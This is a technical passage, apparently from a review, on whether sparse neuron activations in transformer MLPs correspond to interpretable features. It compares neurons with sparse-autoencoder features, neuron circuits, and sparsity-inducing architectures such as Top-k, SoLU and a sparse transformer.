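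Deng and colleagues then applied the measure to every layer of four small BERT models. The number of active features was lowest at the embeddings, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern for neurons in T5 and their vision transformers, where the fraction of active neurons tended to be highest in the first few and last few layers. If both kinds of sparsity had the same cause, we might expect them to rise and fall together across layers. But these are different models, and Deng and colleagues didn't analyse MLP neurons. Counting active neurons and active features in the same layers of one ReLU model would be a fairer test.

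## Do the neurons match the features that dictionary learning finds?

Most features that dictionary learning finds involve many neurons rather than matching a single one, and most neurons take part in many features. But a few hundred neurons can explain one specific behaviour as well as a similar number of learned features can. The studies count the neurons needed to detect a property of the text, the learned features that are active, or the neurons a behaviour depends on. None of these counts is the number of neurons active on a token.

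### One neuron for French, three for "social security"

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues asked how few neurons are enough to tell whether a text has a given property. They studied seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 properties, such as the language of a text or a word's part of speech. For each property, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the activations of at most k neurons in one layer. If a probe does well with k = 1, that neuron detects the property almost by itself.

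One neuron was often enough to identify a property that holds throughout a text. The researchers found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that are active on French text, on code in the programming language Go, or on US patent documents. The Go neuron is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. When they set the French neuron in the smallest model to zero, the model's loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while its loss on other text barely changed. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

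The results were different in early layers, where the researchers looked for neurons that respond to one of 21 two-word terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", but not to either word in other combinations. They found many that seemed almost perfect, but on a wider range of text these neurons were also active on many unrelated phrases. One responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", so its activity alone doesn't show which phrase is in the text. But when the researchers added up the activations of three neurons that all respond to "social security", the total separated the term almost perfectly from everything else in their data.

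This kind of code works better if neurons are rarely active. Suppose three neurons all respond to one phrase and otherwise overlap only by chance. If each is active on 2% of tokens, all three will be active together by chance on about 8 tokens in a million, compared with one in eight if each is active on half of all tokens. Sparse firing can therefore help a model tell features apart even though each neuron has many meanings, so it isn't evidence that the neurons match the features.

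The neurons' weights provide some indirect evidence that early layers use such codes. An idealised network that detects many phrases with few neurons needs large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless enough of its inputs are active together. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

The number of neurons a probe needs can mislead about whether each neuron has a single meaning. A probe for living female footballers might need three neurons because the model has a separate neuron for each of "living", "female" and "football", all with a single clear meaning. And one neuron separated the titles of scientific papers from other text very well, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect its score.

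In larger models, the number of neurons needed per property was lower for programming languages and facts about people, but hardly changed for parts of speech or two-word terms. For some simple properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. The researchers suggest that a large model may replace a general neuron with several specific ones. For example, instead of one neuron for all words in capitals, it might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

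### Neurons and learned features in a one-layer model

Dictionary learning doesn't need labels, so it can find properties that a probe would miss because no one had thought to label them. Bricken and colleagues used it in *Towards Monosemanticity* to compare neurons directly with learned features. They trained the 4,096-feature autoencoder mentioned earlier on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons.

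One of the researchers then scored neurons and features for how clear and consistent their meaning was, without knowing which were which. The examples covered weak as well as strong activations, because many neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by the texts that activate them most. The researchers also had an AI model guess which tokens each neuron or feature makes more likely, and checked whether a second transformer, trained from a different random start, had similar neurons and features.

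| | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Median human score, out of 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Correct guesses about tokens made more likely (50% by chance) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in the second model | 0.46 | 0.72 |

A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't guess the neuron's meaning. The rater scored only 162 neurons and features in total, but the features did better than the neurons in all three comparisons. The features don't account for the whole layer. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text.

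One of the learned features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron resembles this feature. The neuron whose activity correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates that neuron.

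The feature's direction has coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 of the 512 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The feature therefore goes with lower activity in some neurons. Something else must activate those neurons, since a ReLU neuron's output can't go below zero. The previous section's limit on how many neurons a feature can use assumed that active features only switch neurons on, so the limit is looser if features also reduce the activity of some neurons.

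In a replication published alongside the paper, Neel Nanda examined how widely features spread across neurons in another one-layer model, which uses GELU. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of the features, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% were spread over many neurons. The features' directions still seemed related to the neurons, since their coefficients had more extreme values than would be expected of unrelated directions. The share of widespread features could be quite different in a ReLU layer with 3% of its neurons active, where a feature that raised hundreds of activations would be easy to notice.

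### How often do features and neurons fire?

In one of the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained, the features fell into two clusters by how often they were active, one centred on about one token in 100,000 and the other on about one in 10 million. The researchers could interpret almost all the features in the more frequent cluster but almost none in the rarer one, which they suspect is an artefact of training the autoencoder.

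In T5's first encoder layer, 99% of the neurons were active on more than 1% of tokens, which is at least a thousand times as often as a feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens. T5 is a different model, so this is only a rough comparison, but we would expect a large gap if each neuron takes part in many features. Part of the gap also comes from the method, because an autoencoder's training penalises active features.

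The rate also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 it had three: one mainly for letters, another for digits, and a third for strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 it had many more. Each narrower feature is active on fewer tokens, but a larger dictionary has more features that could be active on any given token. The number of features in a layer, unlike the number of neurons, therefore depends on how finely the researcher chooses to divide the layer's activity.

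### Neurons that fire together

If features are combinations of neurons, a more direct way to find them is to look for neurons that tend to be active together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, did this with a technique called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They recorded the MLP activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product:

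A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a list of neuron weights that can be positive or negative. Y contains the strength of each feature on each token. These strengths can't be negative, so the method can only build a token's activations by adding features. It also sets all but the largest weights in each feature to zero.

Suppose three neurons have activations of (3, 1, 0) on "Monday" and (3, 0, 1) on "Sunday". Dictionary learning could use these two lists as its features, each with a strength of 1 on its own day and 0 on the other. The features share the first neuron, which responds to both days, and each has one neuron of its own.

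The weekday features that the researchers found in GPT-2 models have this structure. In GPT-2 Large, they raised the activations of the neurons shared by all seven days and measured the change in the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. The logits of all seven days rose by 4.7 to 6.0. When they raised the activations of the neurons exclusive to one day, that day's logit rose by 0.5 to 4.5, and the other days' logits fell in 40 of 42 cases.

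A neuron from the shared group would confuse someone searching for a Monday neuron, because it is also active on the other days, but it has a sensible meaning of its own. So some of the mismatch between neurons and features may arise because a model builds specific features from more general parts, as in the example of the female footballer, rather than because it packs unrelated features into the same neurons.

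The researchers also tested the features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. More than three-quarters responded more strongly to sentences written to match their descriptions than to neutral ones, which is about as good as publicly available sparse autoencoders. In every layer tested, amplifying these features was better at steering the model's text towards a topic than amplifying features from the autoencoders.

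These results show that a small group of neurons can be enough to detect or promote a concept. But because the method deletes small weights, they don't show that the models themselves use only a few neurons per feature. Shafran and colleagues also extracted at most 400 features at a time, compared with up to 131,072 in the one-layer study. With so few features, the method may find mainly broad concepts and miss the rare ones that make superposition useful. Barez and colleagues note that large-scale comparisons with sparse autoencoders are still limited.

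### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and compared the logits of the correct verb ("are") and the incorrect one ("is"). Some sentences included a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of the four sentence types in the task, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested them on another 40 pairs.

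They gave every neuron a score for its estimated effect on the difference between the two logits, and kept the neurons with the highest scores. They then replaced the activations of all the other neurons with their averages over the dataset and measured how much of the difference remained. If m is the average logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit intact − m with every neuron averaged) / (m in the full model − m with every neuron averaged)

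Suppose the difference is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with every neuron averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then 3.3 / 3.5, or 94%. The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which they averaged the circuit's neurons and left the others alone. If the difference falls to 0.7, the same formula gives 6%, which means little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features needed to be about as large as the neuron circuits. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, neurons were also competitive with learned features.

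### Why earlier comparisons favoured learned features

Earlier studies had concluded that circuits made of neurons are much larger than circuits made of learned features. Arora and colleagues made two changes to how those studies measured neurons.

The first change was to measure each neuron's activation before the layer multiplies it by the output weights. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector. Each entry sums contributions from every neuron in the layer, so it isn't a neuron in the sense used here. A single active neuron can change all 4,096 entries of Llama's output vector, so a circuit may need many entries to capture that neuron's effect. Measuring activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

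The second change was to replace Integrated Gradients with RelP, a better way of estimating each neuron's effect. Integrated Gradients moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired sentence, and averages the gradient over those steps. This is slow, and the result can be noisy in deep models. RelP computes the gradient once, in a simplified copy of the model that treats part of each nonlinear function as a constant.

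At a pre-activation of z = 2, SiLU's sigmoid factor is 0.88 and its output is 1.76. Multiplying SiLU's ordinary slope at that point by z gives 2.18, which overstates the output. RelP holds the sigmoid fixed, so the slope is 0.88 and the product is exactly 1.76. A gated MLP multiplies the gate by the second projection, and attributing the result through both factors would count it twice, so RelP halves the gradients there. The researchers used the simplified copy only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

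Circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of learned features when researchers used Integrated Gradients, but not when they used RelP. Much of the apparent advantage of learned features on this task therefore came from how researchers measured the neurons.

### A small circuit in a busy layer

This result concerns circuit sparsity, which is different from activation sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a gated SiLU model, needed about 48% of its neurons to stay within 1% of its benchmark accuracy. That is about 6,900 neurons per layer on an average token, compared with 200 in the whole model for subject-verb agreement.

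One reason for the difference is that choosing between "is" and "are" is a tiny part of what a language model does, whereas the benchmarks test many abilities. Another is that the circuit test replaces a neuron's activation with its average over the dataset, which leaves out neurons whose activation never changes. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on every sentence, whether the subject is singular or plural, its average is also 5, so the replacement has no effect and the neuron stays out of the circuit, however important its contribution is. Circuits of 200 neurons could therefore exist in a model where every neuron is active on every token.

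A small circuit doesn't prove that its neurons have single meanings either, since a neuron that helps with verb agreement may do something unrelated in other texts. The paper's case study offers some evidence on meaning. The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for outputting the name of a capital. Changing the activations of the Texas group made the model output the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of a group altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

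By rescaling the activation of a single neuron from the group for capitals, Arora and colleagues could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital for most of the 50 similar questions. Such neurons can therefore be useful units for explaining a model. But the 23 neurons were selected for having clear descriptions, so we can't infer from them what a typical neuron in the circuit is like.

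### Sparse autoencoders find features in random networks too

Comparing neurons with dictionary features assumes that those features reflect something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores for sparse autoencoders can show this. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In some of these versions, the token embeddings were also random.

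For each autoencoder, an AI model wrote descriptions of 100 features. It then judged, from a description alone, whether the tokens highlighted in a text were ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. The autoencoders also often reconstructed the activations of random and trained models similarly well.

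A further control suggests why. The researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the word "the" never had the same embedding twice. The descriptions were then hardly better than guessing. In a model with random weights, "the" always starts with the same vector, and later layers preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to find a feature for "the". Such a feature is sparse and easy to describe, but it comes from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

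Features in later layers of trained models tended to respond to a greater variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract properties, whereas features in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found that many of the resulting features responded to a single token. They couldn't make sense of most of the others. Both studies suggest that training adds meaningful features, but the scores that Heap and colleagues tested are a poor way to detect the difference.

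Training on random images was enough to make neurons in vision transformers fire sparsely, and running meaningful text through an untrained model is enough for dictionary learning to find sparse, describable features. So finding both sparse firing and such features in a trained language model isn't, on its own, strong evidence that the two are connected.

### Partly random dictionaries score almost as well

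Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, later left the language model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the feature directions were random and stayed fixed. In another, the directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. In a third, the weights that determine when each feature is active were random and fixed. The scores of these versions came close to those of fully trained autoencoders:

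| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The similarity limit allows more learning than it seems to, because a direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6. Good scores for that version therefore don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones. However, two quite different dictionaries can do about equally well on these measures, so the measures can't establish whether an autoencoder has found a model's true features.

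The researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Each data point had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 features out of 3,200. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which allows the same number of active features on every data point, recovered 43%.

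These data may be harder than real activations. With 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, the limit d/log n from the previous section is about 12, so 20 active features is more than a simple network is guaranteed to identify. A language model must be able to recover its own features, so it may pack them less tightly. Even so, the test shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

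### Comparing the number of active neurons with the number of active features

Researchers largely decide how many features an autoencoder uses per token. Heap and colleagues set theirs to use exactly 32, for both random and trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues trained versions that averaged between 80 and 320. These numbers don't measure how many features the model itself uses, so they aren't a good comparison for the 83 neurons active on an average token in a T5-Base layer.

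Deng and colleagues tried to measure the number of active features instead of setting it. Their method still penalizes feature strengths, so they first tested it on artificial data where that number was known. Counting all features with nonzero strength overestimated it. Their preferred measure, which weighs features by strength, was accurate up to about 20 active features and then levelled off, so it can't distinguish 50 from 100. Its values for token embeddings were within the accurate range.

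They also found that models with longer embedding vectors had more active features per token, but the number grew more slowly than the length of the vectors. Similarly, the number of active neurons in T5 grew more slowly than the width of the layer. The similarity is suggestive at most, because one result is about embeddings and the other is about MLP neurons in a different model.

The study's main evidence for sparse features is the comparison with normally distributed vectors in the previous section. An experiment by Heap and colleagues weakens that evidence for everything except the token embeddings. They passed data built from sparse features and data drawn from a normal distribution through a small untrained MLP. Measured with autoencoders, the two sets of outputs were almost equally sparse, although the inputs were very different. A layer deep inside a transformer could therefore look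 sparser than normally distributed vectors just because its input has passed through earlier layers. Token embeddings haven't passed through any layers, so the result for them still stands.

None of the studies discussed here tests whether layers with a lower active fraction have fewer active features, or features that are easier to interpret. That would be the most direct test of whether the two kinds of sparsity are related. T5-Base would be a good model to use, because the active fraction varies about tenfold between its layers. Researchers could train autoencoders of the same size on every layer's neuron activations and record how many features each needs to reach the same reconstruction error.

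The test would need a control, because a layer with few active neurons always has a sparse description in which the neurons are the features. Researchers could shuffle each neuron's activations across tokens, independently of the other neurons. This would keep each neuron's firing rate but destroy any tendency for particular neurons to fire together. If the autoencoders needed far fewer features for the real activations than for the shuffled ones, the layer would have structure beyond sparse firing. Comparing this difference across layers would show whether it is related to the active fraction.

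## Does making activations sparser make neurons easier to interpret?

Making activations sparser can make neurons easier to interpret, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning. The largest gain comes from a small language model in which only eight neurons per layer can be active on a token. Other ways of increasing sparsity have had mixed results, and one of them may have hidden some features instead of separating them. If neurons in ordinary transformers fire rarely because each detects its own feature, making them fire even more rarely should give them clearer meanings, so these experiments help test that explanation of natural sparsity.

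### How much sparsity can a model afford?

Several groups have made models sparser for other reasons, mainly to save computation, and their results show how little this can hurt performance. Li and colleagues built the Top-k transformer, in which each MLP keeps its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the toy MLP in the first section would keep neuron 3's activation of 3 and drop neuron 1's activation of 1, so its output would be (0, 3) instead of (2, 3).

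With this limit in place throughout training, T5 nearly matched its usual accuracy at k = 64, and the vision transformer ViT did at k = 256. Without the limit, T5-Base averages about 83 active neurons per layer for each token, and ViT-B/16 averages about 194. The limits are close to these averages, so they probably have the most effect on tokens and layers with unusually many active neurons.

A tighter limit of 128 made ViT more robust without lowering its normal accuracy:

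| Test on ImageNet | Ordinary ViT | ViT with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy after training with 40% random labels | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy after training with 80% random labels | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The limit also seems to make wrong labels harder to memorise. When 80% of the labels were random, the ordinary model's accuracy on new images started to fall after about 45,000 steps, while the restricted model kept improving until the end of training. But none of these tests measures what individual neurons respond to.

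The Top-k transformer still computes every pre-activation before choosing the k largest. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture that uses some of the MLP's existing parameters to predict, with little computation, which neurons will be active. It also replaces the usual sorting step with a faster approximation. A model with this architecture, trained with the recipe for Google's Gemma 2 models, was competitive on standard benchmarks with only 8% of its MLP neurons active. Each token also attends to at most 256 others. Together, these changes cut the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of 2.5 and made text generation up to 1.79 times as fast on a CPU and up to 1.40 times as fast on a GPU.

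*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit. The researchers trained gated ReLU models to minimise

prediction loss + λ · (average absolute activation)

An L1 penalty on activations lets a model use more neurons on some tokens than on others. With a coefficient of λ = 0.00002, the penalty reduced the average number of active neurons per layer in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 911 to fewer than 30, out of 5,632, so more than 99% of activations were zero. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2% with the penalty and 46.4% without it. For a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 48.8% with the penalty and 49.1% without it.

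There isn't much room to make activations sparser, because performance started to drop when fewer than 0.5% of neurons, about 28 per layer, were active. Prediction loss may also be more sensitive than task accuracy. The researchers call a loss increase of up to 2% negligible, but if the loss is 2.5, a 2% increase raises perplexity by about 5%.

They also found that, among common tokens, informative words such as "Vermont", "Greeks", "formaldehyde" and "enduring" activated the most neurons. Pieces of web addresses, such as "doi" and "nih", activated the fewest, along with "doesn" and "couldn", whose next token is easy to predict. The first few tokens of a sequence also activated far more neurons than later ones. The researchers interpret these results to mean that the model does more work when a token carries a lot of information or has little context before it.

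The high count for "Vermont" would also make sense if each active neuron stood for one feature, since there is more to represent about a US state than about a piece of a web address. The high counts at the start of a sequence fit this idea less well, because the model has processed almost no text by then and should have fewer properties of it to represent. The number of active neurons doesn't show whether each one has a single meaning.

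### SoLU made neurons clearer but may have hidden features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed an activation function specifically to make neurons easier to interpret. With their function, SoLU, the activation of neuron i is

zᵢ · exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the z's are the pre-activations of all the neurons in the layer. Neurons with large pre-activations therefore suppress the others, although they don't usually push them to exactly zero.

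SoLU favours features that line up with single neurons. In a layer of four neurons, for example, a feature that uses one neuron might produce pre-activations (4, 0, 0, 0), which SoLU turns into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature that uses all four might produce (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector that also has length 4, but SoLU turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.

On its own, SoLU made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after it restored normal performance in models with up to about 50 billion parameters. But normalisation rescales the whole vector to a standard size, so it can bring back a feature spread across many neurons that SoLU has shrunk.

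Some of the researchers compared the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages on which it was strongly active and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and about 35% of ordinary ones.

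In the 64-layer model, the shares of interpretable neurons were 42% and 33%. The raters judged only 60 neurons of each kind per model size, so a difference of nine points could easily be due to chance. Part of the gain in smaller models may come from the extra normalisation rather than from SoLU. In a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU, the share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the other two.

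The researchers then looked for features that SoLU might have hidden. One of them sorted around a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. When the neuron was only weakly active, unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation than before it. The check was informal and covered one neuron, but the result is what one would expect if spread-out features were passing through the layer as small activations. Someone who looked only at the activations before normalisation could miss these features.

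Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their rating method because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. This is a particular problem for SoLU, which was designed to change the balance between strong and weak activations. The ratings therefore show that SoLU makes the strongest activations easier to explain, but not that it gives neurons a single meaning.

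### Why a neuron can keep two meanings even when it fires alone

Bricken and colleagues found neurons with unrelated meanings even when only one neuron could be active at a time. Their example with one neuron and four features shows how such neurons can lower the loss, and the same thing happens with more neurons.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, exactly one of which is active on each token. The text has eight equally common features that never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. The model can't give every feature its own neuron. It could give three features a neuron each and leave the other five to the fourth neuron, or it could assign two features to every neuron:

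| Features per neuron | Neurons with one meaning | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 and 5 | 3 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

In the first arrangement, the model predicts the next token perfectly for three features. For the other five, it has to give five tokens a probability of 1/5 each, so the loss is ln 5, or 1.61. These five come up five-eighths of the time, so the average loss is 1.01. In the second arrangement, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Language models train with cross-entropy, so training favours the second arrangement, in which no neuron has a single meaning. The loss doesn't depend on which features share a neuron, so nothing in the example favours pairing features with related meanings.

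The last column shows why this argument depends on the loss function. If the model instead minimised the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, both arrangements would be equally good. Bricken and colleagues point out that squared error doesn't always favour neurons with several meanings, which is one reason they use it to train sparse autoencoders.

The frequency of each feature also matters, and a very common feature can have a neuron to itself. If one of the four features in the earlier one-neuron example is present on 70% of tokens and the others on 10% each, a neuron that responds only to the common feature gives a loss of 0.33, while one that also responds to a rare feature gives 0.44. Most features of text are rare, though, so this exception probably applies to few neurons.

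With eight neurons, each feature could have its own neuron, and the loss would be zero. Sparsity is therefore more likely to give neurons clear meanings in a wide layer trained on simple text, because there are fewer features per neuron.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

The model in *Sparse Transformer* comes close to those conditions. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations (about 0.1%) can be active on a token. During training, the researchers gave new random weights to neurons that almost never fired, which kept dead neurons at 3.5%.

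They used GPT-4o-mini to score 100 randomly chosen neurons. For each neuron, the model described what the neuron responds to, based on the passages that activated it most, then used the description to classify 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
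| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Same width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Same prediction loss | 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Smallest | 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

The two middle rows serve as controls and show that width alone doesn't explain the sparse model's score. Worse prediction doesn't explain it either, because the 1,024-neuron model predicts text as well as the sparse model does. The models without a limit still use ReLU, so the comparison shows the effect of making activations sparser than ReLU alone does.

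Some of the improvement could come from the test itself. When a neuron is active on only 0.1% of tokens, a rough description may be enough to tell the passages that activate it from those that don't. A description could also list several unrelated meanings and still score well. The researchers partly addressed these problems by examining 20 random neurons at several levels of activation, and found one specific concept for each. One neuron responds to words for planning, another to the moral at the end of a story, and another to loud noises.

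The sparse model also has small circuits. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to keep at least 95% of the probability that the model gave to its next token, and the median was 12 neurons. The limit on active neurons makes this circuit sparsity easier to achieve, since no more than 40 neurons can be active on a token across all five layers.

Neurons can lose their separate meanings when a layer becomes narrower and denser, even if its function hardly changes. This happened in the dense, 1,024-neuron copy of one of this model's layers, mentioned earlier. The researchers measured how active each neuron in the copy was, on average, when a given original neuron fired. About 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of a typical copy neuron's activity. One neuron in the copy combined four original neurons that help predict body parts, verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together",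 and expressions of time after "upon". Because the copy changes both width and sparsity, it doesn't show which matters more.

The model also provides a test for dictionary learning, because each MLP's output is a sum of at most eight known neuron directions. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one layer, with the correct number of features and the correct number active. On average, the learned feature closest to a neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 to it, while the closest of 8,192 random directions in this space would have a similarity of roughly 0.24. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, did better, at 0.709. So a mismatch between an autoencoder's features and a model's neurons doesn't by itself prove that the neurons are the wrong units.

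### Lower entropy doesn't always mean a single meaning

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied a similar limit to each layer's output instead of its MLP neurons. In a 24-layer model, only 64 of the 1,024 entries in each token's vector could be nonzero, except in the last two layers. These entries are part of the residual stream, so the results don't directly concern MLP neurons.

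The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activity was spread over the vocabulary. In the restricted layers, entropy was between 6 and 7, equivalent to an even spread over about 400 to 1,100 tokens. In the early layers of an ordinary model, it was above 9.3, equivalent to more than 10,000 tokens. Entropy rose again in the last two layers, where the limit didn't apply, so the limit probably caused the difference.

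But a unit that responds to ten unrelated words has very low entropy despite having ten meanings. Takahashi and colleagues tried to account for this with a second measure, based on how much the similarities between the embeddings of a unit's preferred tokens vary. This measure was also lower in the sparse model, but a unit whose preferred tokens are all equally unrelated would score well on it too.

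The sparse model also predicted text worse, with a validation perplexity of 14.96, compared with 11.76 for the ordinary model. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 56.3%. The two models were equally wide, but this comparison doesn't control for performance, which *Sparse Transformer* does.

### Chess models give mixed results

In chess, the position on the board is known, so neurons can be checked against it without a human or an AI model judging what they mean. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained language models on written records of chess games. For each property of the board, such as which piece is on a square, they found the neuron that detected it best. The coverage score is the average F1 of these neurons, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses.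 A second score measures how well the board can be reconstructed from the neurons.

Wider MLPs had higher coverage, although a wide layer also has more neurons to pick the best from. Replacing GELU with ReLU, or keeping only the largest activations, usually raised coverage too, especially in larger models, but the sparsest settings were not always the best. The researchers tried an L1 penalty but dropped it because it barely reduced the number of active neurons and was hard to tune. This leaves open whether a penalty that produces sparse activations, like the one in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, also makes neurons easier to interpret.

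A more detailed comparison gave less consistent results:

| Type of MLP | Activation function | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary | ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary | SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Mixture of experts | GELU | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Mixture of experts | ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |

The ordinary models had similar prediction losses, between 0.213 and 0.216. SoLU scored lower than GELU on both measures, even though SoLU's inventors found that it made neurons easier to interpret. Their raters judged only the strongest activations, while the chess scores measure whether a neuron identifies a property across many positions.

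The mixture-of-experts models use two experts per token, with 2,048 neurons each. In these models, ReLU reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166, or 4%, which is close to the natural sparsity of T5 and OPT. Coverage hardly changed, but reconstruction improved considerably. In the ordinary models, ReLU scored slightly lower than GELU on both measures, so its effect on interpretability depended on the rest of the architecture. Switching to ReLU is the closest of these interventions to natural sparsity, because ReLU allows exact zeros without requiring a particular number of them.
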